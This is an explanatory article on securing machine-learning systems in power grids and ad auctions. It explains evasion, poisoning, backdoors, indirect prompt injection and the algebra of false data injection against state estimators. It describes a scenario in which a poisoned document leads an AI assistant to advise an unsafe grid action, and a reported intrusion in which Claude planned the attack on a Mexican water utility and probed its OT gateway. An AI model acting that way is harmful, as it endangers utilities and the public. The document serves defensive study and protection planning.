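# Security of AI systems in intelligent infrastructure and digital advertising

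## How AI runs infrastructure and advertising systems, and how it is attacked

Securing AI systems in intelligent infrastructure and digital advertising means keeping machine-learning models reliable against people who want to make them fail. Power grids, water plants, traffic systems and advertising platforms use these models to forecast demand, detect faults, set prices and place bids, often without a person reviewing each decision. An attacker can falsify a model's inputs, corrupt its training data, or extract private information by querying it repeatedly. The damage ranges from a wasted advertising budget to a pump or power line running outside its safe limits.

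In *A National Research Agenda for Intelligent Infrastructure*, Mynatt, Clark and colleagues (2017) define intelligent infrastructure as traditional physical infrastructure (roads, bridges, buildings, power networks) with embedded sensing, computing and communications. They expected it to report present conditions, such as the water level in a storm drain, recommend immediate responses, such as rerouting traffic, predict problems, such as flooding on a particular street, and inform long-term investment. In 2017 this was largely a research agenda. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) reports that electric utilities now use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven outputs, and outputs that nobody can audit, hold back wider use.

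Each of these services relies on a learning-based back end, a system that uses models learned from data to make or support operating decisions. Besides the model, the back end includes the feeds that bring in data, the software that turns a prediction into an action, and the records engineers later use to retrain the model. An attacker can target any of these parts, so this section follows one decision through the whole system, first on a power grid and then in an advertising market.

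### From a meter reading to a power plant's instructions

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) serves more than 27 million customers from about 1,250 generating units, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). It must constantly keep supply equal to demand, because an imbalance moves the alternating current's frequency away from its target of 60 hertz.

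The cycle begins with telemetry, the stream of measurements from the field. In ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), a training course, the companies that represent power plants report each plant's operating limits every few seconds. Other instruments measure voltages and flows on the network. These readings are noisy, some are wrong, and they do not cover every point on the grid. A program called a state estimator therefore combines them with a model of the network and computes the most plausible condition of the whole, filtering out noise and detecting gross errors on the way, as ERCOT's *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2017) explains. It can do this because the measurements overlap. Power flowing into a substation has to come out somewhere, so a single faulty meter contradicts its neighbours. (Several meters falsified together need not contradict anything, which is the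 idea behind false data injection.)

PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, has run a state estimator that takes in 46,837 telemetry points and works minute by minute, according to FMLink's *New PJM state estimator provides big picture of the transmission grid*. PJM then uses the result to test whether each of about 3,000 possible events would endanger reliability.

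The operator next needs to forecast demand, and it can use learned models to do this. ERCOT has built tools to forecast two quantities that older methods handle badly: the charge left in the grid's batteries, and the consumption of large customers who can cut their use at short notice. Each tool forecasts two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and also a day and a week ahead. The main forecast averages seven kinds of model, most of them built from decision trees, and a neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT's staff see the results in an internal web tool and use them to analyse problems in the market, so a person still decides whether to act on these particular forecasts.

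Some forecasts feed into automated decisions. PJM (2016) describes a dispatch program that runs automatically every five minutes and draws directly on the load forecast, the state estimator's output, and data on outages and network constraints. The program uses a calculation called security-constrained economic dispatch, which searches for the cheapest combination of plant outputs that meets demand within the limits of the plants and transmission lines. The calculation is commonly run every five minutes because it has to capture the latest state of the system, as PJM's *SCED Overview* notes. In Texas, it produces a target output for each plant, awards of reserve capacity, and prices.

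This kind of dispatch is ordinary optimisation with no learned component, but it is still vulnerable because it relies on a demand forecast. An attacker who can alter the forecast can make the program compute the cheapest schedule for the wrong demand without tampering with the optimiser.

The grid also has faster, simpler controls that don't depend on a demand forecast. Every four seconds, ERCOT compares the grid's frequency with 60 hertz and adjusts the output of plants that have sold it this service. If the frequency falls to 59.7 hertz, relays disconnect certain large customers within half a second. Because of these controls, a corrupted forecast would probably cost money and use up reserves well before it caused a blackout. The metered demand later becomes part of the historical data used to train the next version of the forecasting model.

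### Where the models sit

Engineers describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, a scheme of levels that runs from the machinery up to the business offices. In December 2025 the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries used it to map AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The map, in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), looks like this in outline:

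| Purdue level | What sits there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training models and finding deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection or load balancing |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room displays and supervisory systems for one process | Early signs of equipment trouble |
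| 3: site-wide supervision | Historical databases, support for all or part of a company's area | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models, AI agents, analysis of exported OT data |

Predictive models are mostly used at levels 0 to 3, and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5. A grid control centre fits the scheme a little awkwardly because its "site" may cover half a continent, but state estimation, forecasting and dispatch come closest to level 3. The meters are at level 0, and the equipment that relays their readings is at level 1. A water company or a city traffic department has much the same layers, with pumps or signals at the bottom.

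The level gives a first idea of what an error can do. Near the bottom, a wrong output may reach a valve before anybody notices. Near the top, there is usually a person between the output and the equipment, but there are also far more connections to the outside world. However, CISA warns that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, which opens a path from outside directly to the lower levels.

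### From a page load to a bill

The back end of an online advertising system goes through a cycle comparable to that of an infrastructure system. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Empowered Real-Time Bidding for Online Advertisement Auctioning* (Tang and Yu, 2022) describes the usual steps. When someone opens a web page with an empty advertising space, the page sends a request to an ad exchange. The exchange adds information about the visitor (the page address and the visitor's IP address) and the publisher, then passes the request to companies that buy on behalf of advertisers. Each company estimates what the view is worth and returns a bid. The exchange picks a winner, sets the price, charges the winner and tells the publisher which advert to show. The auction usually takes less than 100 milliseconds. On a large search or shopping platform, one company may play several of these roles, but the steps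 are similar.

Most of the value estimate comes from click-through rate (CTR) prediction: a model, trained on past views and clicks, estimates the probability that this person will click on this advert. Where advertisers pay per click, the platform commonly ranks them by

$$\text{score} = \text{bid per click} \times \text{predicted CTR}$$

which is the income the platform would expect from one view if the winner paid its full bid.

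Suppose advertiser A bids $2.00 and has a predicted CTR of 1%, while B bids $1.00 with a predicted CTR of 3%. Multiplying bid by predicted CTR gives scores of 0.02 and 0.03, so B wins with half the bid. If the winner pays only what it needs to stay ahead, B pays 0.02 / 0.03, or about $0.67 per click, and a thousand views bring 30 clicks and $20. If an attacker then raises the model's prediction for A to 1.6%, perhaps with fake clicks, while the real rate stays at 1%, A's score becomes 0.032 and A wins at about $1.88 per click. A thousand views now bring 10 clicks and $18.75. The advert people were more likely to click is no longer shown, but the platform's income has fallen by only about 6%, which somebody watching revenue alone could easily miss.

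Advertisers seldom enter bids by hand. With auto-bidding, an advertiser states a goal and some limits, and software converts them into a bid for each auction, using predictions of how each view will perform (Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru, 2024, *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*). The platform or a third party may own this software. One widespread technique, which *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) analyses, gives each advertiser a multiplier between 0 and 1 that scales down all its valuations to keep total spending within budget. If A values a click at $2.50 and its multiplier is 0.8, it bids $2.00, as in the example.

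Advertisers judge a campaign by its cumulative result rather than by any single auction, and *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (2023) models them this way. This helps attackers, because a small loss spread over a million auctions looks like ordinary variation.

After the advert appears, a filter removes invalid traffic, meaning views and clicks that do not come from genuine human interest, and the platform bills the advertiser for the rest. The contract determines which actions are worth faking. Tang and Yu distinguish payment per thousand views, per click, and per later action such as a purchase. Payment per action is harder to exploit with a simple clicking program, but it lets a dishonest advertiser under-report purchases and so underpay the publisher. Finally, the log of views and clicks is used for further training, where any fake click the filter missed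 counts as evidence of what people like.

### The basic attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, supply the standard vocabulary.

An evasion attack leaves the trained model alone and changes its input so that it gives a wrong output. The usual way to state the problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

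In this formula, $f$ is the model, $x$ the unaltered input, $y$ the correct answer, and $L$ a measure of error. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that makes the error largest. For a demand forecast, $x$ might be yesterday's readings and today's temperatures, and $y$ the demand that follows.

The kind of attacker the formula describes depends on how one measures the size of the change. If $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the largest change to any one reading, the attacker can alter every meter slightly. If it is the number of readings changed, the attacker controls a few meters and can set them to anything. A model that withstands one of these attackers may fail against the other, so a claim of robustness means little unless the claimant states the bound. Some small changes are also impossible in practice. The formula was developed around images, where any pixel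 can take almost any value. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks carried over directly from such settings to network traffic produce inputs that could not exist. Grid readings that violate the laws of electricity would have the same defect. In advertising, money and the fraud filter limit what an attacker can change.

A poisoning attack corrupts the data a model learns from. The attacker may want to ruin the model's overall performance, cause errors on a few chosen cases, or plant a backdoor, which is a pattern that triggers a wrong output whenever it later appears in the input. To use a backdoor, the attacker must influence both the training data and the input at the time of use. This is difficult in many settings, but less so where the same advertisers and publishers supply data every day.

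Leakage is the loss of private information through the model's behaviour. Someone who can only submit queries may still be able to tell whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference), reconstruct parts of that data, or copy the model itself. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the output. This addresses the risk to records but does not stop someone from copying the model.

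Attacks can also target availability. Vassilev and colleagues include queries designed to make a model use more time and energy than usual. In an auction that closes after 100 milliseconds, this delay can make a bid arrive too late to count.

An attacker's knowledge of a model matters as much as their access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but engineers assume it to test the worst case. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs but can still succeed. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool an image classifier, and an attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and use that attack on the target. An advertiser who can see where its own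 adverts appear, or a power trader who receives a new price every five minutes, already collects outputs in the normal course of business.

It is unclear whether real attackers use optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite an examination of 4,600 web-page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. About 100 were deliberate attempts at evasion, using cropping, masking and blurring. This is good evidence that attackers use crude methods, but weaker evidence that they don't use sophisticated ones, because an attack that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain.

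Strategic bidding and indirect prompt injection are attacks that do not require tampering with data in the ordinary sense. Strategic bidders use valid bids to push a learned auction or price in their favour. Indirect prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model will read while doing another task.

### How far the two settings resemble each other

Outsiders supply much of the input data for the models that grid operators and advertising platforms use. Plant owners send telemetry and price offers, while publishers, advertisers and anyone with a browser send page requests and clicks. In both settings, software acts automatically on the models' outputs, and the outcomes can become training data. This feedback is a bigger problem in advertising because a platform observes clicks only on the adverts it shows. If a model's prediction for an advert is too low, the platform seldom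 shows that advert and so collects little data that could correct the error. A grid operator can measure actual demand whatever its model predicted, although customers who respond to prices complicate this too.

Infrastructure and advertising differ most in physical danger. Operational technology (OT) systems can release chemicals, operate dams and direct traffic, and damaged equipment such as a burnt-out transformer has to be replaced. Advertising fraud mainly takes money, and wrong charges can be refunded, but criminals also use adverts to deliver malicious software.

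The frequency of attacks is harder to establish. Tang and Yu list many kinds of advertising fraud without giving their rates. The incentives are clearer. Where a publisher is paid for every click, a fake click earns money immediately, and anyone can try again a second later. Falsifying a grid measurement earns nothing automatically, except perhaps for someone trading in the market, and usually requires access that outsiders lack. Attacks on advertising are therefore probably small and constant, and attacks on infrastructure rare and deliberate. If so, an advertising platform can test its defences against real attackers every day, while a grid operator has to rely much more on simulation.

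Advertising is much faster than grid dispatch only in individual decisions. An auction is over in a tenth of a second, but platforms typically update their auto-bidders' parameters about every 30 minutes, according to *PlatformBid* (2026). Grid dispatch is updated every five minutes. Defenders of bidding software may therefore have more time to check an update than defenders of dispatch inputs do.

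Predictions also differ in how soon they can be checked. A five-minute demand forecast can be checked five minutes later. A click follows a view within moments if it comes at all, but a purchase may take days, and nobody may ever know for certain whether a real person meant to click. If a model predicts that a generator will fail in a month and engineers replace a part to prevent it, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

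Even grid operators, who see outcomes quickly, can be slow to detect bad inputs. When ERCOT analysed anomalies in its market prices, it found that most came from erroneous data fed into dispatch. Its rule-based checks were slow and error-prone, and some problems could go undetected for more than six months, so it is developing a machine-learning detector. ERCOT was describing mistakes rather than attacks, but a falsified input would enter by the same route and face the same checks.

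## Working out who can attack the system and what they could gain

Threat modelling means working out in advance who could interfere with a system, how they would do it, and why they would bother. For a learning-based back end, the work goes in this order:

1. Ask whether the job needs a learned model at all.
2. List the models and the components that vendors supply.
3. List every input and everyone who can write to it.
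4. Record what each model may do without a person's approval.
5. Rank the possible attacks by access, gain and harm.

### From the first question to a list of inputs

CISA advises operators of operational technology (OT) to check whether an established technology already meets their needs before they turn to AI, and to account for the extra hardware and security work that a model brings. It gives the example of a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company first sets its targets, which include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare. Setting targets first lets the company compare AI fairly with a simpler method, such as an alarm on excessive vibration. But the only risk mentioned in the example is that engineers replace equipment too early. A threat model also has to include missed failures, because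 an attacker would more likely want the AI to miss a real one.

The list of models should include those the operator did not deliberately buy. Some are built into OT devices. Others are public chatbots that staff use to troubleshoot faults or write code by pasting in operating data, a practice that Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) call shadow AI in *SoK*, a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO. For each model, the owner needs to know the version, where it runs, who can update it, and whether the vendor can access the operator's data from outside.

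A list of who can alter a system's inputs should include people who can physically reach its sensors, as well as people with passwords. For a forecaster that uses temperatures, that means everyone who can get near the thermometer. In April 2026 the French weather agency, Météo-France, complained to police of tampering with the system that measures Paris's daily temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Twice that month, users of the betting site Polymarket had won money on unexpected temperature spikes. Betting volume on each of those days was more than double the usual level, and technicians inspected the station before the agency complained, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

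The fraud is only suspected, and it targeted a bet rather than a power grid, but a false reading at a public weather station can reach everyone who uses its data. Such a reading might substantially shift a demand forecast that relied heavily on the nearest airport's station, though it would probably have very little effect on one built from many stations.

The record of what a model may do unaided should state which setting, schedule or price the output changes, by how much, how soon, and who can stop it. The same forecasting software might advise an operator in one company and feed dispatch every five minutes in another, where a false temperature matters far more.

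### Ranking the attacks

Access covers both the inputs an attacker can reach and what the attacker has to know. Power grid studies differ in how much knowledge they assume. *QSTAformer* (2025), which tests a model for judging voltage stability, assumes partial knowledge. It leaves out black-box attacks because they usually need many queries, which are inefficient and easy to detect in critical infrastructure. *HKD-ACPA* (2026) describes an attack that avoids live queries. The attacker collects measurements from part of the grid and a record of the attack detector's past outputs, trains a substitute model on them, and uses it to design a small number of false readings. Monitoring for suspicious queries would not reveal this preparation, so the owner also has to find out who holds old logs, including contractors and former suppliers.

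Some attacks also require engineering knowledge. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) finds that the physical limits on grid readings can cause simple methods borrowed from attacks on image classifiers to fail. Researchers have bypassed the grid's standard check for bad data by adapting a stronger method. An attacker would probably need a good description of the network to do the same. This is one reason to protect the network diagrams and equipment lists that CISA says have lasting value to adversaries.

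Gain and harm need separate columns because attackers choose targets for what they can gain, while the operator and its customers suffer the harm. If the Paris suspicion is right, somebody corrupted a public weather record to win a bet and had no reason to care who else used it. A publisher who fakes clicks wants to be paid for them, and any damage to the CTR model is a side effect.

Suppose a utility buys weather forecasts from an outside supplier and its load forecaster feeds dispatch without review. Its table might look like this, with the most pressing attack first:

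| Input | Who can write to it | What they could gain | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather feed | The supplier, the supplier's own sources, anyone with the feed's credentials | Profit on power trades or weather bets; disruption | Dispatch for the wrong demand, higher costs, fewer reserves |
| Recent demand readings | Field technicians, the telecoms supplier, an intruder in the OT network | Disruption; trading profit | The same, though consistency checks may catch a lone false reading |
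| Model updates | The forecasting vendor, an intruder at the vendor | Disruption of several customers at once | Errors that appear when the attacker chooses |
| Demand history used for retraining | Metering staff, database administrators | A lasting bias in the forecast | Slow losses that are hard to trace |

The weather feed ranks first because an attacker can corrupt it without entering the utility's network. Malicious model updates could do more damage, but the attacker has to compromise the vendor first. A utility that lets its vendor install updates remotely, with no test beforehand, should rank model updates first.

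For a CTR model that a platform retrains on its click logs, and that ranks adverts with nobody checking individual auctions, the order might be:

| Input | Who can write to it | What they could gain | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click log | Anyone with a browser, publishers, operators of automated clicking programs | Payment per click; a better rank for one advert; a rival's budget used up | Wrong charges at once, wrong predictions after retraining |
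| Details in the page request | Publishers, visitors' browsers | A higher price for poor advertising space | Advertisers overpay |
| Advert text and images | Any advertiser | A predicted CTR above the true one | Better adverts lose auctions |
| Training code and model updates | The platform's engineers, software suppliers | Influence over a great many auctions | Large losses that are hard to trace |

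An attacker can carry out the first attack in this table without breaking into anything. The same click log is used for both billing and training, whereas in the utility's table different parties control access to the live inputs and the training history, at least until live readings are added to the history.

These rankings are judgements, because few operators have the data to estimate how likely any of the attacks is. Multiplying scores for access, gain and harm would only make them look more exact. Recording the reason for each position is more useful, because someone can then change the order when a supplier or a connection changes.

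### Checking what suppliers deliver

Both tables include an attack that the operator can't defend against alone, because it enters through a supplier. The first check is a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components that lets the owner find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. CISA tells operators to request one, and to ask how the vendor has built AI into the product and where the models run. CISA's minimum contents for the list are the same for AI software as for any other software, so the list may leave out the training data and the origin of the model, and the buyer has to ask for them separately. Tools that produce fuller lists for AI are still immature, according to Thapa and colleagues.

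Signed updates let the operator detect tampering between the vendor and its own equipment. The vendor uses a secret key to compute a signature from the update file, and the operator's equipment checks it with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the file since it was signed, but it can't detect whether an attacker corrupted the training data before then. Thapa and colleagues point out that signatures and component lists establish where a model came from and that nobody has changed it, but don't prove that it behaves safely. Ordinary testing may also miss a backdoor, because the model can pass every test that doesn't contain the trigger. The operator therefore also needs to limit where it first installs an update, watch how the model behaves there, and keep the previous version ready to restore.

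The contract has to cover what no inspection of the file can reveal. CISA's recommendations amount to four demands:

- Data use. The vendor states whether it will train on the operator's data, where it keeps the data and how it encrypts them. A pressure reading that would otherwise soon lose its value may persist for years in a model trained on it.
- Notice of model faults. The vendor reports any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Ordinary notices of software flaws could miss this, since a model can give dangerous advice with no bug in its code.
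- Connectivity. The vendor says whether the product can run on the operator's premises without constant access to the internet or the vendor's cloud.
- The right to switch AI features off. The contract sets out the conditions, and the operator has the control.

A right to switch a feature off is of little use if the device stops working without it, so the buyer should test the device with the feature off before accepting the equipment. Small water companies may have trouble getting such terms from a large manufacturer. If a vendor refuses, the operator can record the refusal and take it into account when ranking the product's risks.

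### What a list of attack types leaves out

Threat tables treat each attack separately. The CSIRO review, published in August 2026, asks instead how AI changes the way trouble starts, spreads and ends in critical infrastructure, and sorts the answers into five dimensions:

- Capability emergence: what AI newly enables attackers and defenders to do.
- Infiltration pathways: how a compromise enters through data, models or suppliers.
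- Cross-system propagation: how a failure in one system reaches others.
- Control authority: whether people can still understand and overrule what the system is doing.
- Response capacity: whether the organisation can detect, contain and recover from the failure.

Thapa and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an imagined grid operator that gives its staff a vendor's AI assistant. The assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets, notes on the network's layout, vendor advisories and internal procedures. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, or a model update, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks correct. A tired employee with little time accepts it. The action changes protection settings or dispatch assumptions and strains neighbouring systems. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which slows the recovery.

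One false document became a problem for the whole grid because the operator had no quick way to check the advice, several tools shared one source, and the vendor and the utility had not settled who should investigate. Parts of the event could be classified as prompt injection, data poisoning, supply-chain compromise and deception of the operator. Each label is accurate and points to a defence, but none of them covers these causes.

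The framework adds two questions to every row of the tables: what else uses this data or output, and who could stop the damage in time? Comparing the utility's battery and load forecasts will not reveal a false temperature if both use the same weather feed. If an advertising platform's auto-bidders and auction rely on the same click predictions, one corrupted log distorts both the bids and the ranking.

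The framework is less helpful for ranking risks. The review covers 226 sources, of which 157 bear on capability emergence and only 23 on cross-system propagation, but it notes that these counts reflect what the literature covers, not how often either occurs. One mechanism it describes is a poisoned forecast that leads to a dispatch error, a cascade of relays and an outage across several systems. The review concedes that evidence for such cascades is sparse, and on a real grid the fast frequency controls would have to fail or be overwhelmed first. The review is also about general-purpose AI such as language models, so applying its questions to a load forecaster or a CTR model extends it beyond its stated scope.

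### What attackers have done

The public record for 2026 mostly describes attackers who used AI rather than attackers who targeted it. In January an unknown intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how the intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the work and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. While surveying the network, Claude identified a server that linked the office systems to the utility's operational technology (OT) and judged it a valuable target, although the intruder had shown no earlier interest in OT. Claude then compiled likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had reached the OT. The main attack program Claude wrote was 17,000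 lines long and used only publicly known techniques. Dragos concludes that current AI models give attackers no new ways to attack industrial equipment but make that equipment easier to find.

In August, U.S. agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 controllers, small industrial computers that run machinery in water plants, energy facilities and factories. According to NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), attackers use internet scanning services to find exposed controllers, then run AI-generated scripts that mimic legitimate monitoring tools and can read and alter a controller's memory and program. The agencies do not name the attackers but judge that they are probably doing reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) links the activity to attacks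 on U.S. water systems by suspected Iranian hackers.

Those attacks changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution, according to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). A British power plant also reportedly shut down for four days, with no effect on the wider supply. Experts told Sabin that AI had reduced the time and expertise such attacks require without changing the basic method. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports tests that support this view, in which Claude could help develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use.

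The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a December 5 warning, describes automated campaigns against several infrastructure sectors since at least October. (*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the FBI now calls AI "super intelligence" because of a presidential order.) The techniques in the warning target login pages, programming interfaces and cloud accounts, not pumps or circuit breakers. But the Monterrey intruder also began in the office network, then looked for a way into the systems that control physical equipment.

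This record mainly changes the access column of the utility's table. An operator can no longer assume that an intruder will fail to recognise an industrial gateway or take weeks to learn how a controller works. The FBI also reports that attackers are hijacking the credentials that programs use to connect to one another. A weather feed commonly depends on such a credential, and the FBI advises replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones that permit a single task.

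None of these incidents was an attack on a learned model. A brief search of public reports found no case in which someone deliberately manipulated an infrastructure operator's model. The closest was the suspected tampering in Paris, which involved data that such a model might use. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, but that total does not show how many concerned infrastructure or advertising.

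The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that no attacks have occurred, because a manipulated forecast looks much like a poor one. Even ERCOT's accidental data errors could go unnoticed for months. Advertising has no reliable count of attacks either, but fake clicks are a well-known form of fraud. They routinely corrupt CTR models when the filter misses them, though the fraudsters often do not intend this.

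## Protecting the measurements and forecasts that infrastructure relies on

The state estimator's consistency check catches a lone faulty meter, but it misses an attacker who changes several meters' readings in the right proportions. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011) gives the full account of this attack, which Liu, Ning and Reiter first published in 2009. A few lines of algebra prove that the attack evades the check and show which meters the operator has to protect.

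### How false readings pass the consistency check

A grid's buses are the points, such as substations, where its lines meet. The state estimator tries to find the voltage angle at each one, meaning how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of the voltage at a chosen reference bus. Power flows from a bus that is ahead to a bus that is behind. In the simplified model that Liu and colleagues use, known as the DC model, the meter readings $z$ depend linearly on the list of angles $x$:

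$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $e$ is measurement error, and $H$ is a matrix that the operator builds from the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. With $m$ meters and $n$ unknown angles, $H$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns. There are normally more meters than unknowns, which is why the readings overlap. The estimator computes

$$\hat{x} = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}Wz$$

where $W$ gives more weight to the more accurate meters. It then compares the actual readings with the readings that $\hat{x}$ implies. The difference, $z - H\hat{x}$, is the residual, and the program raises an alarm if the residual's length exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The operator sets $\tau$ by deciding how many false alarms it will put up with.

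Now suppose an attacker adds a vector $a$ to the readings and has chosen it so that $a = Hc$ for some list of numbers $c$. Putting $z + Hc$ into the formula for the estimate gives $\hat{x} + c$, because $(H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}WH$ cancels to nothing but the identity. The new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

which is exactly the old one. If the honest readings passed, so do the false ones, and the estimate has moved by $c$, an error of the attacker's choosing. The false readings are simply those that a healthy grid would send if its angles were $x + c$.

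A grid of three buses joined in a triangle is enough to see this. Give every line a susceptance of 1, so that the flow on a line equals the difference between the angles at its two ends. With bus 1 as the reference, the three metered flows are

$$f_{12} = -\theta_2,\qquad f_{13} = -\theta_3,\qquad f_{23} = \theta_2 - \theta_3$$

and adding the first to the third gives $f_{12} + f_{23} = f_{13}$. Apart from noise, honest readings always satisfy this equation.

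| Readings | $f_{12}$ | $f_{13}$ | $f_{23}$ | $f_{12}+f_{23}$ | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Passes |
| $f_{12}$ raised by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Off by 0.1 |
| $f_{13}$ and $f_{23}$ each lowered by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Passes |

When only $f_{12}$ changes, the estimator spreads the mismatch over the three meters and leaves a residual of $0.1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.058, which sets off the alarm unless the threshold is higher. When $f_{13}$ and $f_{23}$ fall together, there is no mismatch, so the estimator calculates the angle at bus 3 as −0.4 instead of −0.5.

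The power arriving at bus 3 is $f_{13} + f_{23}$, so that error makes its demand appear to have dropped from 0.9 to 0.7. If the operator knows what its generators are producing, the missing 0.2 appears as 0.1 of extra demand at each of the other two buses. Total demand still looks right, but the operator attributes 0.2 of it to the wrong buses.

Liu and colleagues also prove that an attacker who can reach more than $m - n$ meters can always construct such an attack, whichever meters they are. In the triangle, $m - n$ is 1, so any two meters are enough. An attacker who can choose the meters may need only a few, even on a large grid. On a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, 10 meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen angle. When any error would do, an ordinary PC found an attack on at most four meters in about 110 milliseconds.

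The computation is easier than getting the information and access the attack requires. The attacker has to know $H$, which changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance, and has to alter meters that are often inside guarded substations. The DC model is also only an approximation, so readings falsified according to it may have limited effect on a large grid. But an attacker with a full nonlinear model of the grid can apply the same idea by replacing $Hx$ with the nonlinear function and pretending that the state is $x + c$.

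### Which meters to protect

In the triangle example, the operator can rule out every undetectable attack by securing the meters for $f_{12}$ and $f_{13}$, without securing the third. An undetectable change has to satisfy the same equation as the flows, so the change in $f_{12}$ plus the change in $f_{23}$ must equal the change in $f_{13}$. If nobody can falsify $f_{12}$ or $f_{13}$, their changes are zero, so the change in $f_{23}$ must also be zero.

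Bobba and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, give the general condition for detecting these attacks. It is necessary and sufficient to protect a set of basic measurements, meaning a set just large enough to determine every angle by itself. If $H_p$ contains only the rows of $H$ that belong to protected meters, an attack that does not change those meters' readings needs a nonzero $c$ with $H_p c = 0$. No such $c$ exists exactly when the columns of $H_p$ are linearly independent. *Protection Placement for State Estimation Measurement Data Integrity* (2018) uses the same rank condition and calls the result perfect protection.

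The condition can also be described with a graph. Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2018), in *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks*, use the fact that a set of measurements determines every angle if it can be matched to lines that connect all the buses without forming a loop. Lines 1–2 and 1–3 do this in the triangle. Connecting $N$ buses this way takes $N - 1$ lines, so the grid needs at least $N - 1$ protected measurements.

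Perfect protection therefore requires securing many meters. On a 14-bus test grid with 17 measurements, Sanjab and colleagues find that the operator has to protect 13 of them. For the 300-bus grid, the minimum would be 299 of the 1,122 meters. If the operator assumes that an attacker can alter fewer than three meters, protecting only 3 of the 17 measurements on the smaller grid stops every undetectable attack. An attacker who can alter three or more may still go undetected, so whether this protection is enough depends on how many meters a single break-in would expose. If all the readings from a substation pass through one relay device, a single intrusion could give access to dozens of them.

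Defenders can also economize by protecting only the parts of the estimate that matter most. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) gives exact and approximate methods for choosing the fewest measurements that protect a selected set of angles. In *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015) object that all such schemes assume some meters are absolutely secure. They instead let the chance of compromise depend on how much the defender spends on each meter, and look for the smallest budget that is enough to defend against the attacks. This formulation is more realistic, but it requires operators to know how much security a given sum buys, which few can say precisely.

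### From a false estimate to an overloaded line

An attack can shift an estimate without damaging the grid. Many studies simulate the damage with a simplified dispatch calculation, and Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show how misleading this can be in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks to Cause...*. They ran a synthetic 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid roughly as a control room would. Before each dispatch, a program simulates the loss of individual lines and generators, and the schedule must keep the grid within its limits after any one of those losses, a requirement called N-1 reliability.

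In one trial, the attacker targeted the most heavily loaded branch at the hour of peak demand, which was a transformer carrying about 77% of its limit. In the attacker's simplified model, the transformer was a bottleneck, so false readings that made its load look lighter would lead dispatch to send more power through and overload it. But the real dispatch program included more constraints, and the transformer's limit was not one of those that determined the schedule, so the false readings did not change the actual flow. Attacks on the five busiest branches had much the same result.

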